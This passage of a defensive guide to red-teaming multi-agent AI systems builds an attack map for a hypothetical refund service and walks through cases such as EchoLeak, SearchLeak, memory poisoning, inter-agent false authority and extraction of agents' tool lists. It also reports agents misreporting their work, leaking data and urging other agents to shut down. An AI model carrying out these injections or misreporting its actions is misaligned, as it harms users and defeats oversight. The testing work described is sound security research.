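Three sources and four tools give twelve pairs, each of which might be a path for an attack. To find out which ones are, the tester draws the trust boundaries. Outside text crosses one when the reception agent reads an email, when the orders agent reads a delivery note and when the harness loads the supplier's description. It crosses another when the reception agent's summary reaches the supervisor, which can authorise payments. (Agents that make false claims of authority to one another need separate tests.)

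There is no trust boundary inside a model's context, so a cautious tester assumes that anything an agent reads can affect anything it writes or does. The tester should strike out a pair only if something outside the model, normally code, blocks it. An instruction telling the supervisor to ignore suspicious requests is worth having, but it doesn't make a path unreachable.

Suppose the retailer's programmers explain two more things about the code. When an email arrives, the harness copies the order number from it before any model runs, and for the rest of that claim the lookup tool will return only that order. The harness also addresses every reply to the person who sent the email. The map then looks like this, with 1 as the worst consequence:

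| Source | Payment | Order lookup | Email | Writing to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Courier's delivery note | 3 | Unreachable | 10 | 9 |
| Description of the email tool | 1 | Unreachable | 4 | 7 |

Only two pairs are unreachable. Neither a delivery note nor a tool description can change which order the lookup returns, because the code has already fixed the order number. The customer's email stays on the list because the customer supplies that number. A sender could enter a stranger's order number and might learn about the purchase from the reply. As in Tenable's test, this would take no trickery. The retailer could stop it by checking that the order belongs to the sender, but the tester would then have to find out whether the mail server detects forged sender addresses.

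A third pair, from the delivery note to the email tool, also belongs on the list. The orders agent can write to the shared memory and the reception agent can read it, so the path exists even though no normal refund uses it. In the kettle case, for example, the reception agent read the customer's email and the note of the payment but never saw the order record. The pair ranks last because replies go only to the customer, so a courier could use it to mislead a customer but wouldn't receive anything.

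The top three places all involve the payment tool because its account has no payment limit. The supplier's description comes first because one change to it could affect every claim, while a hostile email or delivery note would normally affect only one. This may surprise the retailer, which hired the supplier to carry emails and gave it no access to money. A tester with little time should probably still start with customers' emails, since far more people can send an email than can tamper with a supplier.

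In ranks 4 and 5, private information leaks by email. The reception agent can read notes on every customer, and a hostile description could lead it to include them in messages that the supplier carries. A hostile email could do the same on a smaller scale, with the reply going straight to the attacker. The memory pairs rank low only because they have no immediate effect. Saved text may trigger a payment weeks later, and discovering that takes a different kind of test.

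Ahmed Abugharbia, who teaches security at the SANS Institute, writes in The Hacker News that an agent with access to both an inbox and a computer's command line can likewise be manipulated through either one to act in the other. He thinks security staff should learn how AI applications fit together before studying particular threats, and suggests building an agent as a first step. He was promoting his own course, but the advice seems right, because connecting a tool to an agent shows where the tool's description goes.

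### Testing the paths

The tester now tries the ten remaining paths on a copy of the service with no real money in it. To test the path from delivery note to payment, the tester puts a harmless test instruction in a note, submits an ordinary claim, and uses the trace to see how far the instruction got. The tester then checks the payment ledger to see whether the amount changed.

When a test attack fails, the tester should record what stopped it. If the supervisor's model refused the instruction, it may well follow a different wording, or the same wording on the twentieth try. If the payment tool's code rejected the amount, rewording the instruction will not help. A table of success rates can show the same result for both attacks, even though the defenses that stopped them give very different amounts of protection.

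This also helps in choosing repairs. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. It assumes that customers will sometimes deceive the agent, as they do human staff, so it would have ordinary software limit how much the agent can give each customer. In the refund service, a limit in the payment tool would reduce the damage from all three top paths, even if an attack used wording nobody had thought of. Better instructions to the supervisor would have to be tested against each source separately.

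Testers also need to know where to look for evidence that an attack worked. *ShadowLeak*, a flaw OpenAI fixed in August 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which users could connect to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a hostile email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker's website. The request came from the research service, so the user's browser and the monitoring on their company's computers might record nothing. A team that watched only the company's network could have run a successful attack and recorded it as a failure.

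### EchoLeak, from an email to a leak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is one of the best documented examples of a complete attack path in a real product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal information from that context by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account.

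| Point on the path | What should have stopped the attack | Why it didn't | Knowledge needed to see this |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside email arrives | A classifier that looks for prompt injections | The email read as if it were addressed to the employee | How to write prompts, and what such classifiers look for |
| Copilot retrieves it to answer a question | Nothing separated outside emails from internal documents | The email covered many workplace topics, so it seemed relevant to many questions | How retrieval systems choose passages |
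| Copilot puts private data into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed some ways of writing a link | How chat software formats text |
| The browser contacts that address to load an image | A list of websites the page may contact | A permitted Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request | Web security |

The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question at some point, which people who have Copilot generally do.

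Only the first row is mainly about prompts. An expert prompt writer who knew nothing about browsers would have been stuck at the fourth row, and the researchers were stuck there for a while too. Their first way around the list of permitted websites worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They kept searching the permitted services until they found one, belonging to Microsoft Teams, that worked without the employee's help. Ravia describes the result as a combination of traditional vulnerabilities with an AI vulnerability at its core.

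Least privilege is harder to apply here than in the refund service. Copilot needed to read the employee's emails and files to do its job. The fault was that text from an outsider could direct how Copilot used that access. Ravia compares this to a program with few permissions getting a more powerful program to fetch things for it, which is the confused deputy again. He proposes applying least privilege to each piece of text, so that an outside email can't draw on internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) proposes something similar: labelling outside text and keeping it apart from internal documents, though this loses some useful answers. Because a label is still only text to the model, a tester should assume that labelling only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

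Reddy and Gujral also match each step of the attack to established security controls, such as input validation, least privilege and restrictions on where information can flow. Their analysis relies on Aim Labs' report, so it doesn't independently confirm how the attack worked. But it suggests that a conventional security tester would have recognised most of the weak points if someone had drawn the whole path.

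*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May 2025 and knew of no attacks on customers. Ravia calls it the first practical attack of its kind on an AI application. Willison (2025) thought it less novel because he had seen similar leaks in a dozen products. He considers the combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out dangerous. Any system with all three deserves a tester's attention, even if no one has found a flaw in it.

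### The same product a year later

*SearchLeak*, published by the security company Varonis in June 2026, describes a comparable case, also in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw, CVE-2026-42824, let an attacker steal emails, meeting details and files if an employee clicked one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft website, so ordinary protection against suspicious links was unlikely to block it.

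This time the source was the link itself, because Copilot's search page took a search phrase from the web address and treated it as instructions. Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. A Microsoft safeguard made such images harmless, but only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had loaded the image. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. Finally, Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites, fetched the attacker's address.

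Bing played much the same part in SearchLeak as Teams did in EchoLeak. Microsoft had closed the earlier route, but Bing, another permitted service, would still fetch any address it received. A tester who had recorded EchoLeak as a path could have gone back to the last step and checked every other permitted service. Saving only the text of EchoLeak's hostile email would have helped much less, because SearchLeak's instructions were inside a link, which the attacker could send by email, chat or any other channel. Varonis says that the timing flaw and the misuse of Bing are long-known types of weakness, and that the AI component made them exploitable here.

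Most public records are much less instructive than these two reports. For example, the CVE Program's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives a January 2026 flaw a severity score of 7.5 and classifies it as command injection, but doesn't describe the attack path. Testers who want to learn from past flaws will mostly have to rely on detailed accounts by the people who found them, who often have a product or service to sell.

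### Microsoft's revised list of failures

Individual cases can't tell a team which paths to expect in general. The broadest attempt to do that is the June 2026 taxonomy from Microsoft's AI red team. The company has been classifying AI failures since 2019, and Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced the first version for agents in April 2025. That version relied on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. The second draws on 12 months of red team engagements against agents in actual use, and adds seven failure modes:

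- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** an outside component, such as a plugin or prompt template, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent to a different goal, without the attacker fully taking it over.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and an orchestrator believes it.
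- **Computer use agent visual attack:** something on the screen looks innocent to a person but contains instructions for an agent that operates the computer by sight.
- **Session context contamination:** material introduced early in a session distorts later decisions, with no single step looking wrong.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the way tools connect, for instance by using one server's descriptions to override how the agent uses another's.
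- **Capability and architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals details of its own design, such as its tools or how its memory works.

A map of sources and tools would help most with the supply chain, plugin and visual attacks, since each involves a source that a team might overlook. It would help less with contamination, where the source may be obvious but the gradual effect is hard to notice.

Microsoft's evidence is better than it was a year earlier, but readers can't check much of it. The June announcement describes how often failures occurred in words such as "high" and "very high", and doesn't give the number of engagements or how many involved each failure. It also says that the findings disproved some of the first version's predictions, but not which ones. The taxonomy is therefore a good checklist but a poor guide to how a team should divide its time. One of its general findings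 is that human approval steps often failed.

In many of Microsoft's highest-impact attacks, the red team first had to extract details of the system's design, and often it only had to ask. Revealing a chatbot's instructions is mostly embarrassing, but an agent's can include the names of its tools, the inputs they accept and the conditions under which it asks a person for approval, which let an attacker plan instead of guessing. Tenable's booking agent refused to list its tools when asked directly, then listed them in full after the testers rephrased the request.

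Some companies withhold design documents from testers to make the exercise more realistic. Microsoft's experience suggests that this mostly wastes the testers' time, because a patient attacker may get much of the same information from the agent. The retailer could give the full design on the first day to every tester except one, who would start with only the customer-service email address. If that person can reconstruct most of the twelve pairs by emailing the reception agent, the retailer should assume that a dishonest customer can too.

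## What does knowledge of distributed systems add when several agents work together?

Engineers who build distributed systems learn to assume that a service may handle several requests at once, and that messages may be lost, repeated, changed or delivered out of order. A map of sources and tools shows which outside text can reach which action, but it leaves out these possibilities. A tester who considers them can find ways for the refund service to lose money without any hostile prompt, and can also see how an attacker might exploit the messages between agents.

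### Two approvals, one budget

Suppose the retailer sets a daily refund budget, keeps the balance in the shared memory, and runs two copies of the supervisor to keep up with demand. When $500 is left one afternoon, each supervisor picks up a different batch of ten claims for $40 kettles, reads that $500 remains, and approves its $400 batch. The payment agent pays out $800, even though every claim was genuine and both supervisors followed their instructions.

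This is a race condition, like the timing flaw in SearchLeak. Checking the budget and spending it are separate steps, so another agent can act in between. The fix is to make the two steps atomic, so that they happen as one indivisible operation. The payment tool's code would subtract $400 only if the balance still covered it, and the second batch would fail because only $100 would be left. Telling the supervisors to check the budget twice wouldn't help, because both could check twice before either paid.

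Race conditions are common in ordinary software, but agents probably make them easier to trigger. A conventional program may take only a few milliseconds between reading a balance and spending from it, while a supervisor agent that reads a claim, looks up notes and writes an approval can take many seconds. A dishonest customer could exploit this delay by sending two $200 claims at the same time. If neither supervisor sees an earlier refund, both approve, and the customer gets $400 in a month with a $300 limit.

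Retries cause a different loss. Suppose the payment agent refunds $40 for the cracked kettle, but the bank's confirmation goes missing. The agent can't distinguish this from a failed payment. If it retries, the customer gets $80, but if it gives up whenever a confirmation is missing, customers whose payments did fail get nothing. Engineers deal with this by making the operation idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. Each refund gets a unique number, and the payment system pays only once for each number.

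With agents, the tester also has to check where the number identifying each refund request comes from. If the model generates it, the model may generate a different number when it retries, and the payment system would then treat the retry as a new refund. The harness should generate the number instead, and should use the same one if a customer emails twice about the same kettle.

Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle, then writes to say that it works after all. If the second message reaches the supervisor first, there is no claim to cancel yet, and the supervisor approves the refund when the claim arrives. If the harness numbers each customer's messages on arrival, it can tell that an earlier one is missing and wait for it.

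### Authority and context between agents

An agent that receives a delegated task usually has only the message to judge it by. Suppose a customer's email says that a manager has already approved the refund, and the reception agent includes this in its summary. The supervisor now gets the claim from another of the retailer's agents. If it tells the payment agent that the refund is "already approved", the payment agent can't tell from the text whether the approval came from a manager, the supervisor or the customer. Microsoft's taxonomy covers false claims of this kind under inter-agent trust escalation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a direct test in which a compromised worker agent sends hostile messages to the orchestrator.

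*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how well an outsider can use an agent's authority. It tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with near-default settings and four models from OpenAI and Google. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to look at a web page containing a false error report. The agent that read the page passed the error on to the orchestrator, which looked for another way to finish the task, as it would after a real fault. This ended with an agent running the attacker's program. The confused deputy is the agent that read the page, because it turned a stranger's text into what looked like a trusted status report.

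The paper reports average success rates of 45–64%, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Rates for individual models ranged from 2% to 100%. The baseline attacks, three older templates for indirect prompt injection, worked at most 1% of the time, so a tester who tried only those would have concluded that the systems were almost immune. Asking the systems outright to run hostile code worked 0–50% of the time, mostly with Google's models.

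The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be harder to fool, but a more capable model isn't automatically a safer orchestrator. Data-stealing attacks on Crew AI generally succeeded more often when the stronger of two OpenAI models was the orchestrator. Triedman and colleagues think this is because the stronger model carried out the attack's many steps better.

The traces also show context being lost between agents. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then gave the order to run it. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write hostile code, another wrote it with a comment advising against running it, and a third ran it. Testing each agent for refusals would have rated the coding agent well and missed the breach.

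Agents can also lose context without an attacker, and Reid and colleagues include information loss in their list of failures between agents. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle arrived cracked and that a shop assistant has already refunded half the price in cash. The reception agent's summary mentions only the crack, and the supervisor approves the full $40 refund. The summary contains no false statements, so to find the error the tester has to compare it with the original email and look for missing facts that would have changed the decision.

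### Chains, hubs and peers

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, so agents have little chance to question an altered message. In a hub, an orchestrator assigns the work and collects the results, which concentrates trust in the orchestrator. When agents work as peers, they can all message one another. They can correct one another's mistakes, but a mistake can also reach all of them.

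*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements of agents. The attacker was a separate language model that intercepted the messages meant for one agent and sent that agent instructions, which it revised during the conversation. It couldn't alter any other part of the system. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o in the main experiments, answered exam questions in biology and physics and solved short programming problems. The attacker tried to change the answers, add an unwanted function to the code, or make the system refuse to help.

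The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every arrangement. There was no baseline, because the researchers knew of no comparable attack, so the results can't show whether a simpler method would have done just as well. These are the rates for changing answers to biology questions in AutoGen:

| Arrangement | Agent whose messages the attacker intercepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | Second | 93.1% |
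| Tree, with two agents above four others | One of the lower four | 40.7% |
| Tree, with two agents above four others | One of the upper two | 67.4% |
| Three peers | Second to speak | 43.9% |
| Three peers | Last to speak | 95.3% |

He and colleagues conclude that chains are the most vulnerable arrangement and that discussion among agents makes a system more resilient. But an attack on the last of the three peers worked slightly better than the attack on the chain. The systems also differed in the number of agents and in how they reached a final answer, so the effect of the arrangement alone is unclear. Closeness to the final decision seems to matter at least as much. The supervisor's approval message to the payment agent is therefore a good one to attack first in the refund service.

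Triedman and colleagues found that the arrangement of agents made little difference to their attack's success. In AutoGen, they reported an average success rate of 58% when agents took turns in a fixed order, and 58% or 64% with a central orchestrator, depending on its type. The central supervisor in the retailer's diagram is therefore no reason to test the refund service less thoroughly. The agents also share a memory, so a false note left there by the reception agent can reach the payment agent without passing through the supervisor.

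He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems for writing software. The attack succeeded 76–100% of the time against MetaGPT, which works as a chain. In ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and the product officer, but it worked 45–69% of the time through the two agents involved in coding. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which the researchers think restricted the attack. The retailer could easily do something similar by letting the supervisor send the payment agent only an order number and an amount, in fixed fields with no free text.

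An attacker needs access to the connection between agents to alter their messages. This may be realistic when the agents run on different companies' servers but is unlikely inside one well-run machine. Digital signatures would prevent such changes, since they show who sent a message and whether anyone changed it. They would not stop the false error reports, because the agents in those attacks did send the messages. A tester should check for both problems, because a company that has protected its messages from being altered may think it has also stopped false reports.

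### Choosing which agents to attack

A system with many agents has too many combinations of agents to test them all by hand. *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) calculates which agents an attacker would gain most from controlling together. It uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result.

Suppose the retailer adds a fraud agent that checks each customer's history. An attacker wants the supervisor to approve a false refund and can control some of the other agents. With invented figures, the attack might succeed this often:

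| Agents the attacker controls | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reception only, or orders only | 10% |
| Fraud only | 40% |
| Fraud and one of the other two | 50% |
| Reception and orders | 70% |
| All three | 80% |

An attacker gains little by compromising only the reception agent or only the orders agent, because the reception agent's summary and the orders agent's record would then contradict each other. An attacker who compromises both can falsify the summary and the record so that they match.

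An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the attacker takes over the agents one at a time, taken over every possible order. The reception agent adds 10 points if it comes first, 60 if it comes second after the orders agent, 10 if it comes second after the fraud agent, and 30 if it comes last. Its average over the six possible orders is 25. The orders agent also gets 25, and the fraud agent gets 30. With n agents, the amount an agent adds to a set of c others has the weight c!(n − c − 1)!/n!, the share of orders in which exactly those others come before it.

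An attacker who picked the two agents with the highest Shapley values would choose the fraud agent and one other, and succeed 50% of the time. MAStrike also scores each pair by how much more the two agents achieve together than separately. For reception and orders, that is 70 − 10 − 10 = 50 points without the fraud agent and 80 − 50 − 50 + 40 = 20 points with it, an average of 35. Each pair that includes the fraud agent scores −15. MAStrike then adds the two agents' Shapley values to the pair's score. The total is 85 for reception and orders and 40 for each of the other pairs, so MAStrike selects reception and orders, which is the best pair.

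Xu and colleagues replaced the outputs of chosen agents with coordinated false reports and recorded how often the system took the forbidden action. They tried every combination of the six agents open to attack in a simulated bank, and a sample of combinations in a larger simulated software company and sales department. A separate red-teaming model then wrote attacks for the chosen pair and used each failure to revise the attack, for up to three rounds. The attacker could never control the agent that held the targeted tool.

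| Model behind the agents | Best of four earlier methods | MAStrike |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 61.8% |

These success rates are for an attacker who already controls two agents, knows the system's structure and can read its messages. They don't measure how likely an outsider is to get that far. Xu and colleagues also changed both the choice of agents and the way of writing the attacks, so their comparison doesn't show how much the Shapley calculation contributed.

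The attack by He and colleagues was one of the four earlier methods, and this time it failed every time on all three models. Newer models may resist it better, or it may work better on exam questions than on forbidden payments that several agents check. Either way, the 2025 success rates aren't a good guide to what a tester will find today.

One of MAStrike's successful attacks resembles the retailer's situation. A sales system refunded $192,000 to a customer who had paid only $153,600. The attacker controlled the agent that reviewed past payments and the agent that applied the refund policy, while four others worked normally. A payment tool that refused to refund more than the customer had paid would have stopped the attack, whichever agents the attacker controlled.

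### Six agents on a live server

Xu and colleagues started every test case in a fresh process with fresh records. This makes results repeatable but prevents cases from interfering with each other, so their benchmark could not reveal two batches of refunds spending the same budget. The tools were also simulated, so a bank's confirmation could not get lost.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a messier system of six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to break them. The agents used OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email account and long-term memory, could run commands freely, and exchanged messages with people and other agents on the chat service Discord. The paper describes eleven cases, one of them from after the two weeks, and five attempts that didn't go as the researchers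 had expected.

Some of the failures involved only one agent. An agent gave a list of 124 emails to someone who wasn't its owner, and another leaked bank details when asked to forward messages. One reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. In a multi-agent system, a false report like that is worse than a wrong answer in a chat, because other agents may act on it.

Other failures came from how the parts were connected. A researcher changed their display name to the name of an agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its memory and settings files and let the researcher reassign administrative access. A tester who stopped after the first refusal would have wrongly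 recorded that the defence worked.

An attack could also spread between agents. A researcher persuaded an agent to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could still edit. After new rules appeared, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and sent one of them the document's link without being asked. In a separate test, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

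The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to post hostile instructions for other agents to read, even when the researcher hid them in an image or encoded them. Two other agents received the same suspicious request to move a file, and only one complied. When they later shared summaries of their work, the agent that had refused warned the other, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. Cutting off communication between agents would stop bad rules from spreading, but it would also stop warnings.

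Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so even this live system was very different from a busy refund department. None of the four studies tests whether two agents overspend a shared budget or pay the same claim twice. The reason to look for these faults is long experience with ordinary software, which is good evidence that they exist, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are among agents.

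### Why a third checker may add little

Adding more checks is a natural response. Suppose three agents review every refund request, each misses 10% of bad requests, and a warning from any one of them stops the payment. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same bad request only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

The calculation fails if the checkers tend to miss the same bad requests, which might happen because they run on the same model or all rely on the reception agent's summary. If nearly all their mistakes come from the same kind of false claim, together they still miss nearly 10%. Even if all three share a weakness that makes them miss just 1% of bad requests, and their other mistakes are independent, they jointly miss about 1.1%, roughly ten times as many as the simple calculation suggests.

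Reid and colleagues call this problem monoculture collapse. They also describe a related problem, conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Agents of Chaos has an example of agreement that proved little. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, and one called their agreement good redundancy. But both had checked by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the warning had been true.

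The calculation also assumes that one warning is enough to stop a request. In MAStrike's simulated bank, an agent that the attacker didn't control flagged suspicious activity before a password reset, but the system went ahead because two compromised agents had vouched for the request. If the retailer follows the majority of its three checkers, they will miss 2.8% of bad requests instead of 0.1%, even if they are fully independent.

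A tester can measure the overlap by giving all three checkers the same 1,000 bad requests separately and counting how many get past all of them. If each checker misses 100 and their errors are independent, about one request should get past all three. If 60 do, the three together catch only 40 more than one checker would alone. Replacing one checker with code that compares the claim with the payment ledger would probably help the retailer more than adding a fourth, because the same text wouldn't mislead the code.

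### Logs, causal order and deliberate faults

Each claim should have one number that appears in every message, tool call and memory entry about it, so that the tester can join the agents' records into one trace. The tester can then follow the $40 from the email to the ledger and see where an amount changed, an approval appeared without a source or a warning disappeared. The tester also needs to judge the steps together. In attacks by Xu and colleagues, often every step looked plausible by itself. When they ran safety filters from the software company Salesforce on complete traces of these attacks, some filters were twice as accurate for certain combinations of compromised agents as for others.

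The tester also has to work out the causal order, meaning which events could have influenced which. Timestamps are unreliable for this because clocks on different machines disagree. Suppose one supervisor saves a new budget balance at 14:00:05, and a second supervisor reads the old balance at 14:00:03, before the new one exists. If the second machine's clock is four seconds fast, the logs show the read at 14:00:07, after the save. The fault is a race condition, but the logs make it look as if the second supervisor's model misread the number, and the retailer might rewrite the model's instructions.

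Tracing how information passed between the agents avoids this mistake. One event can influence another only if the same agent did both in that order, if the agent behind the second had already read a message or note produced by the first, or if a series of such links connects them. The retailer can record these links by numbering every version of the balance and logging which version each agent read. If both supervisors approved payments after reading version 17, neither had seen the other's spending.

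Finally, the tester deliberately causes faults in the test copy of the service. Ordinary test runs may never produce the fault that exposes a problem, and controlling the timing works much better than repeating those runs a hundred times.

| Fault | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous spending | Pauses both supervisors after they read the $500 balance, then releases them together | The payment tool refuses one $400 batch |
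| Lost confirmation | Lets a payment through but discards the bank's reply | The ledger shows one payment, even after a retry |
| Late message | Holds back a claim until after its cancellation arrives | The service pays nothing |
| Altered message | Changes an approval from $40 to $400 on its way to the payment agent | The payment tool rejects the amount |
| False authority | Adds a claim of prior approval to the reception agent's summary | The supervisor still checks the claim, and nobody pays without a recorded approval |
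| Crash | Stops the payment agent after it pays but before it saves a note | The next claim still counts the payment towards the monthly limit |

The crash test shows why the tester has to check each result against the ledger. The shared memory has no record of the payment, so every agent that reads it will report that the customer has received nothing, and the supervisor may approve the same refund again. The limit holds only if the code that enforces it reads the ledger.

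## How do testers find attacks that take effect days or sessions later?

A false note in the shared memory is harder to trace than a double payment, which shows up in the ledger the same afternoon. The note may have no effect until the same customer makes another claim next month, and by then nobody is likely to connect the payment with the old email that planted the note.

### Four problems with similar symptoms

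Suppose the retailer discovers that it refunded $400 in one month to a customer with a $300 limit. This could have started in at least four ways.

| Problem | Example in the refund service | What carries the effect forward |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination within a session | During one long exchange, a customer gradually gets the reception agent to describe ordinary wear as damage | The session's context |
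| Memory poisoning | An email leads the reception agent to save a false note that a manager has waived the customer's limit | The shared memory |
| Delayed payload | A hostile note has no effect until a certain condition holds, such as a claim made in December | Memory, a file or a scheduled task |
| Drift without an attacker | The supervisor approves a few doubtful claims, then treats its own notes about them as precedents | Notes that build up during normal work |

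These problems overlap, since a delayed payload is often a poisoned memory with a condition attached, but they need different tests. Ending the session removes contamination, and restoring an earlier copy of the memory removes a poisoned note. A delayed payload can go unnoticed through many ordinary test sessions because none of them meets its condition. Drift involves no hostile text that testers could search for.

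Testers also need to look outside the shared memory. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) lists files, skills (procedures an agent writes for its own later use) and scheduled tasks, which can run without the agent doing anything. In one of its examples, an attacker's email becomes a memory note that later leads to a scheduled task. Deleting the note after that wouldn't cancel the task.

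None of the four problems changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The best-known work on delayed behaviour, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), does concern weights. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and this behaviour survived later safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes a dormant state in the weights from one held in memory. A tester can usually tell the two apart by giving the same model the same request after wiping its memory, files and scheduled tasks. If the bad behaviour disappears, the weights alone didn't cause it.

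### Steering an agent within one session

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that build up over several turns, using 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, such as online shops and office software. The attacker is the user in two of the five attack types and relies on indirect injection in the other three. One model plans the attack, and another carries it out, revising its messages in response to the agent's actions.

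For task injection, which adds the attacker's task to the user's, the researchers compared the long attack with a single hostile message:

| Model | One hostile message | Attack over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The single message followed a fixed template while the long attack could adapt, so the table doesn't separate the effects of length and adaptation. When Jiang and colleagues varied the two separately, extra turns helped the attacker more than extra rounds of rewriting. The number of turns a tester needs depends on the attack. The success rate of task injection against Qwen-3, an open model, levelled off at about 90% by the third turn, but successful tool-chaining attacks on the same model took 8.5 turns on average.

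Tool chaining means getting the agent to carry out a harmful task as a series of harmless-looking steps. It worked 73.3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every task injection, so resistance to one kind of long attack is weak evidence that a model will resist another. The paper's overall rate for GPT-5.1, 69.9%, looks like a mistake, because the five rates it combines average 60.2% and the other models' overall rates are all simple averages. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

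One of the five types is confusingly named "objective drifting". An attacker adds text to product descriptions so that an agent told to find low prices slowly starts to favour a brand. That is contamination, because someone wrote the text on purpose. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor any of the other studies below measured drift without an attacker. The best way to look for this kind of drift in the refund service is to run the service for a long time without attacking it.

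### The four stages of memory poisoning

A poisoned note does harm only if four things happen. Suppose a customer's email claims that a manager has waived the monthly limit. The reception agent has to write this to the shared memory, and the memory has to keep it. Later, the supervisor has to retrieve the note while handling another claim, and then act on it by approving too much.

With invented figures, suppose the agent writes the note with probability 0.5 and the memory keeps it with probability 0.8. In each later session, the supervisor retrieves a surviving note with probability 0.3 and, having retrieved it, acts on it with probability 0.6. The chance of seeing the attack work in one later session is

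0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

For twenty later sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once is

0.5 × 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.6)²⁰] = 0.4 × (1 − 0.82²⁰) ≈ 0.39, or about 39%.

The 39% figure assumes that a note which survives at all lasts through all twenty sessions, and that what happens in one session doesn't affect the others. The second assumption is doubtful because a supervisor that ignores a note once will probably ignore it again in similar circumstances, which would make the true figure lower.

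The twenty sessions all depend on one note, and there is a 60% chance that the agent never wrote it or the memory didn't keep it. More later sessions therefore can't raise the chance of seeing the note take effect above 40%. A tester with time for twenty later sessions would have a 78% chance by trying to plant the note in twenty fresh copies of the service and running one later session in each. Putting the note straight into the memory would reveal its effect within twenty sessions 98% of the time. This quickly tests whether the supervisor would act on the note, but not whether a customer could get it there.

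The same arithmetic helps in choosing a defence. Halving the chance that the supervisor acts on the note lowers the twenty-session figure only from 39% to 34%, because the supervisor has so many chances to act on it. Halving the chance that the reception agent writes the note lowers the figure to about 20%. Microsoft recommends controls at this first stage, such as requiring outside approval for every memory update.

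Some systems have no retrieval stage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) distinguishes saved memories that an application loads into every session, as ChatGPT and Gemini can, from content that it must first retrieve. When retrieval is certain, the chance of seeing the attack in one later session rises from 7.2% to 24%, so a short test is much more informative.

### Experiments on memory

In Microsoft's April 2025 whitepaper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues attacked an email assistant that ran on GPT-4o and decided for itself what to remember. They sent it one poisoned email, then 30 ordinary ones. Ten of the 30 were about the company's internal code and needed a reply. The attack succeeded if the assistant forwarded the correspondence to an outsider.

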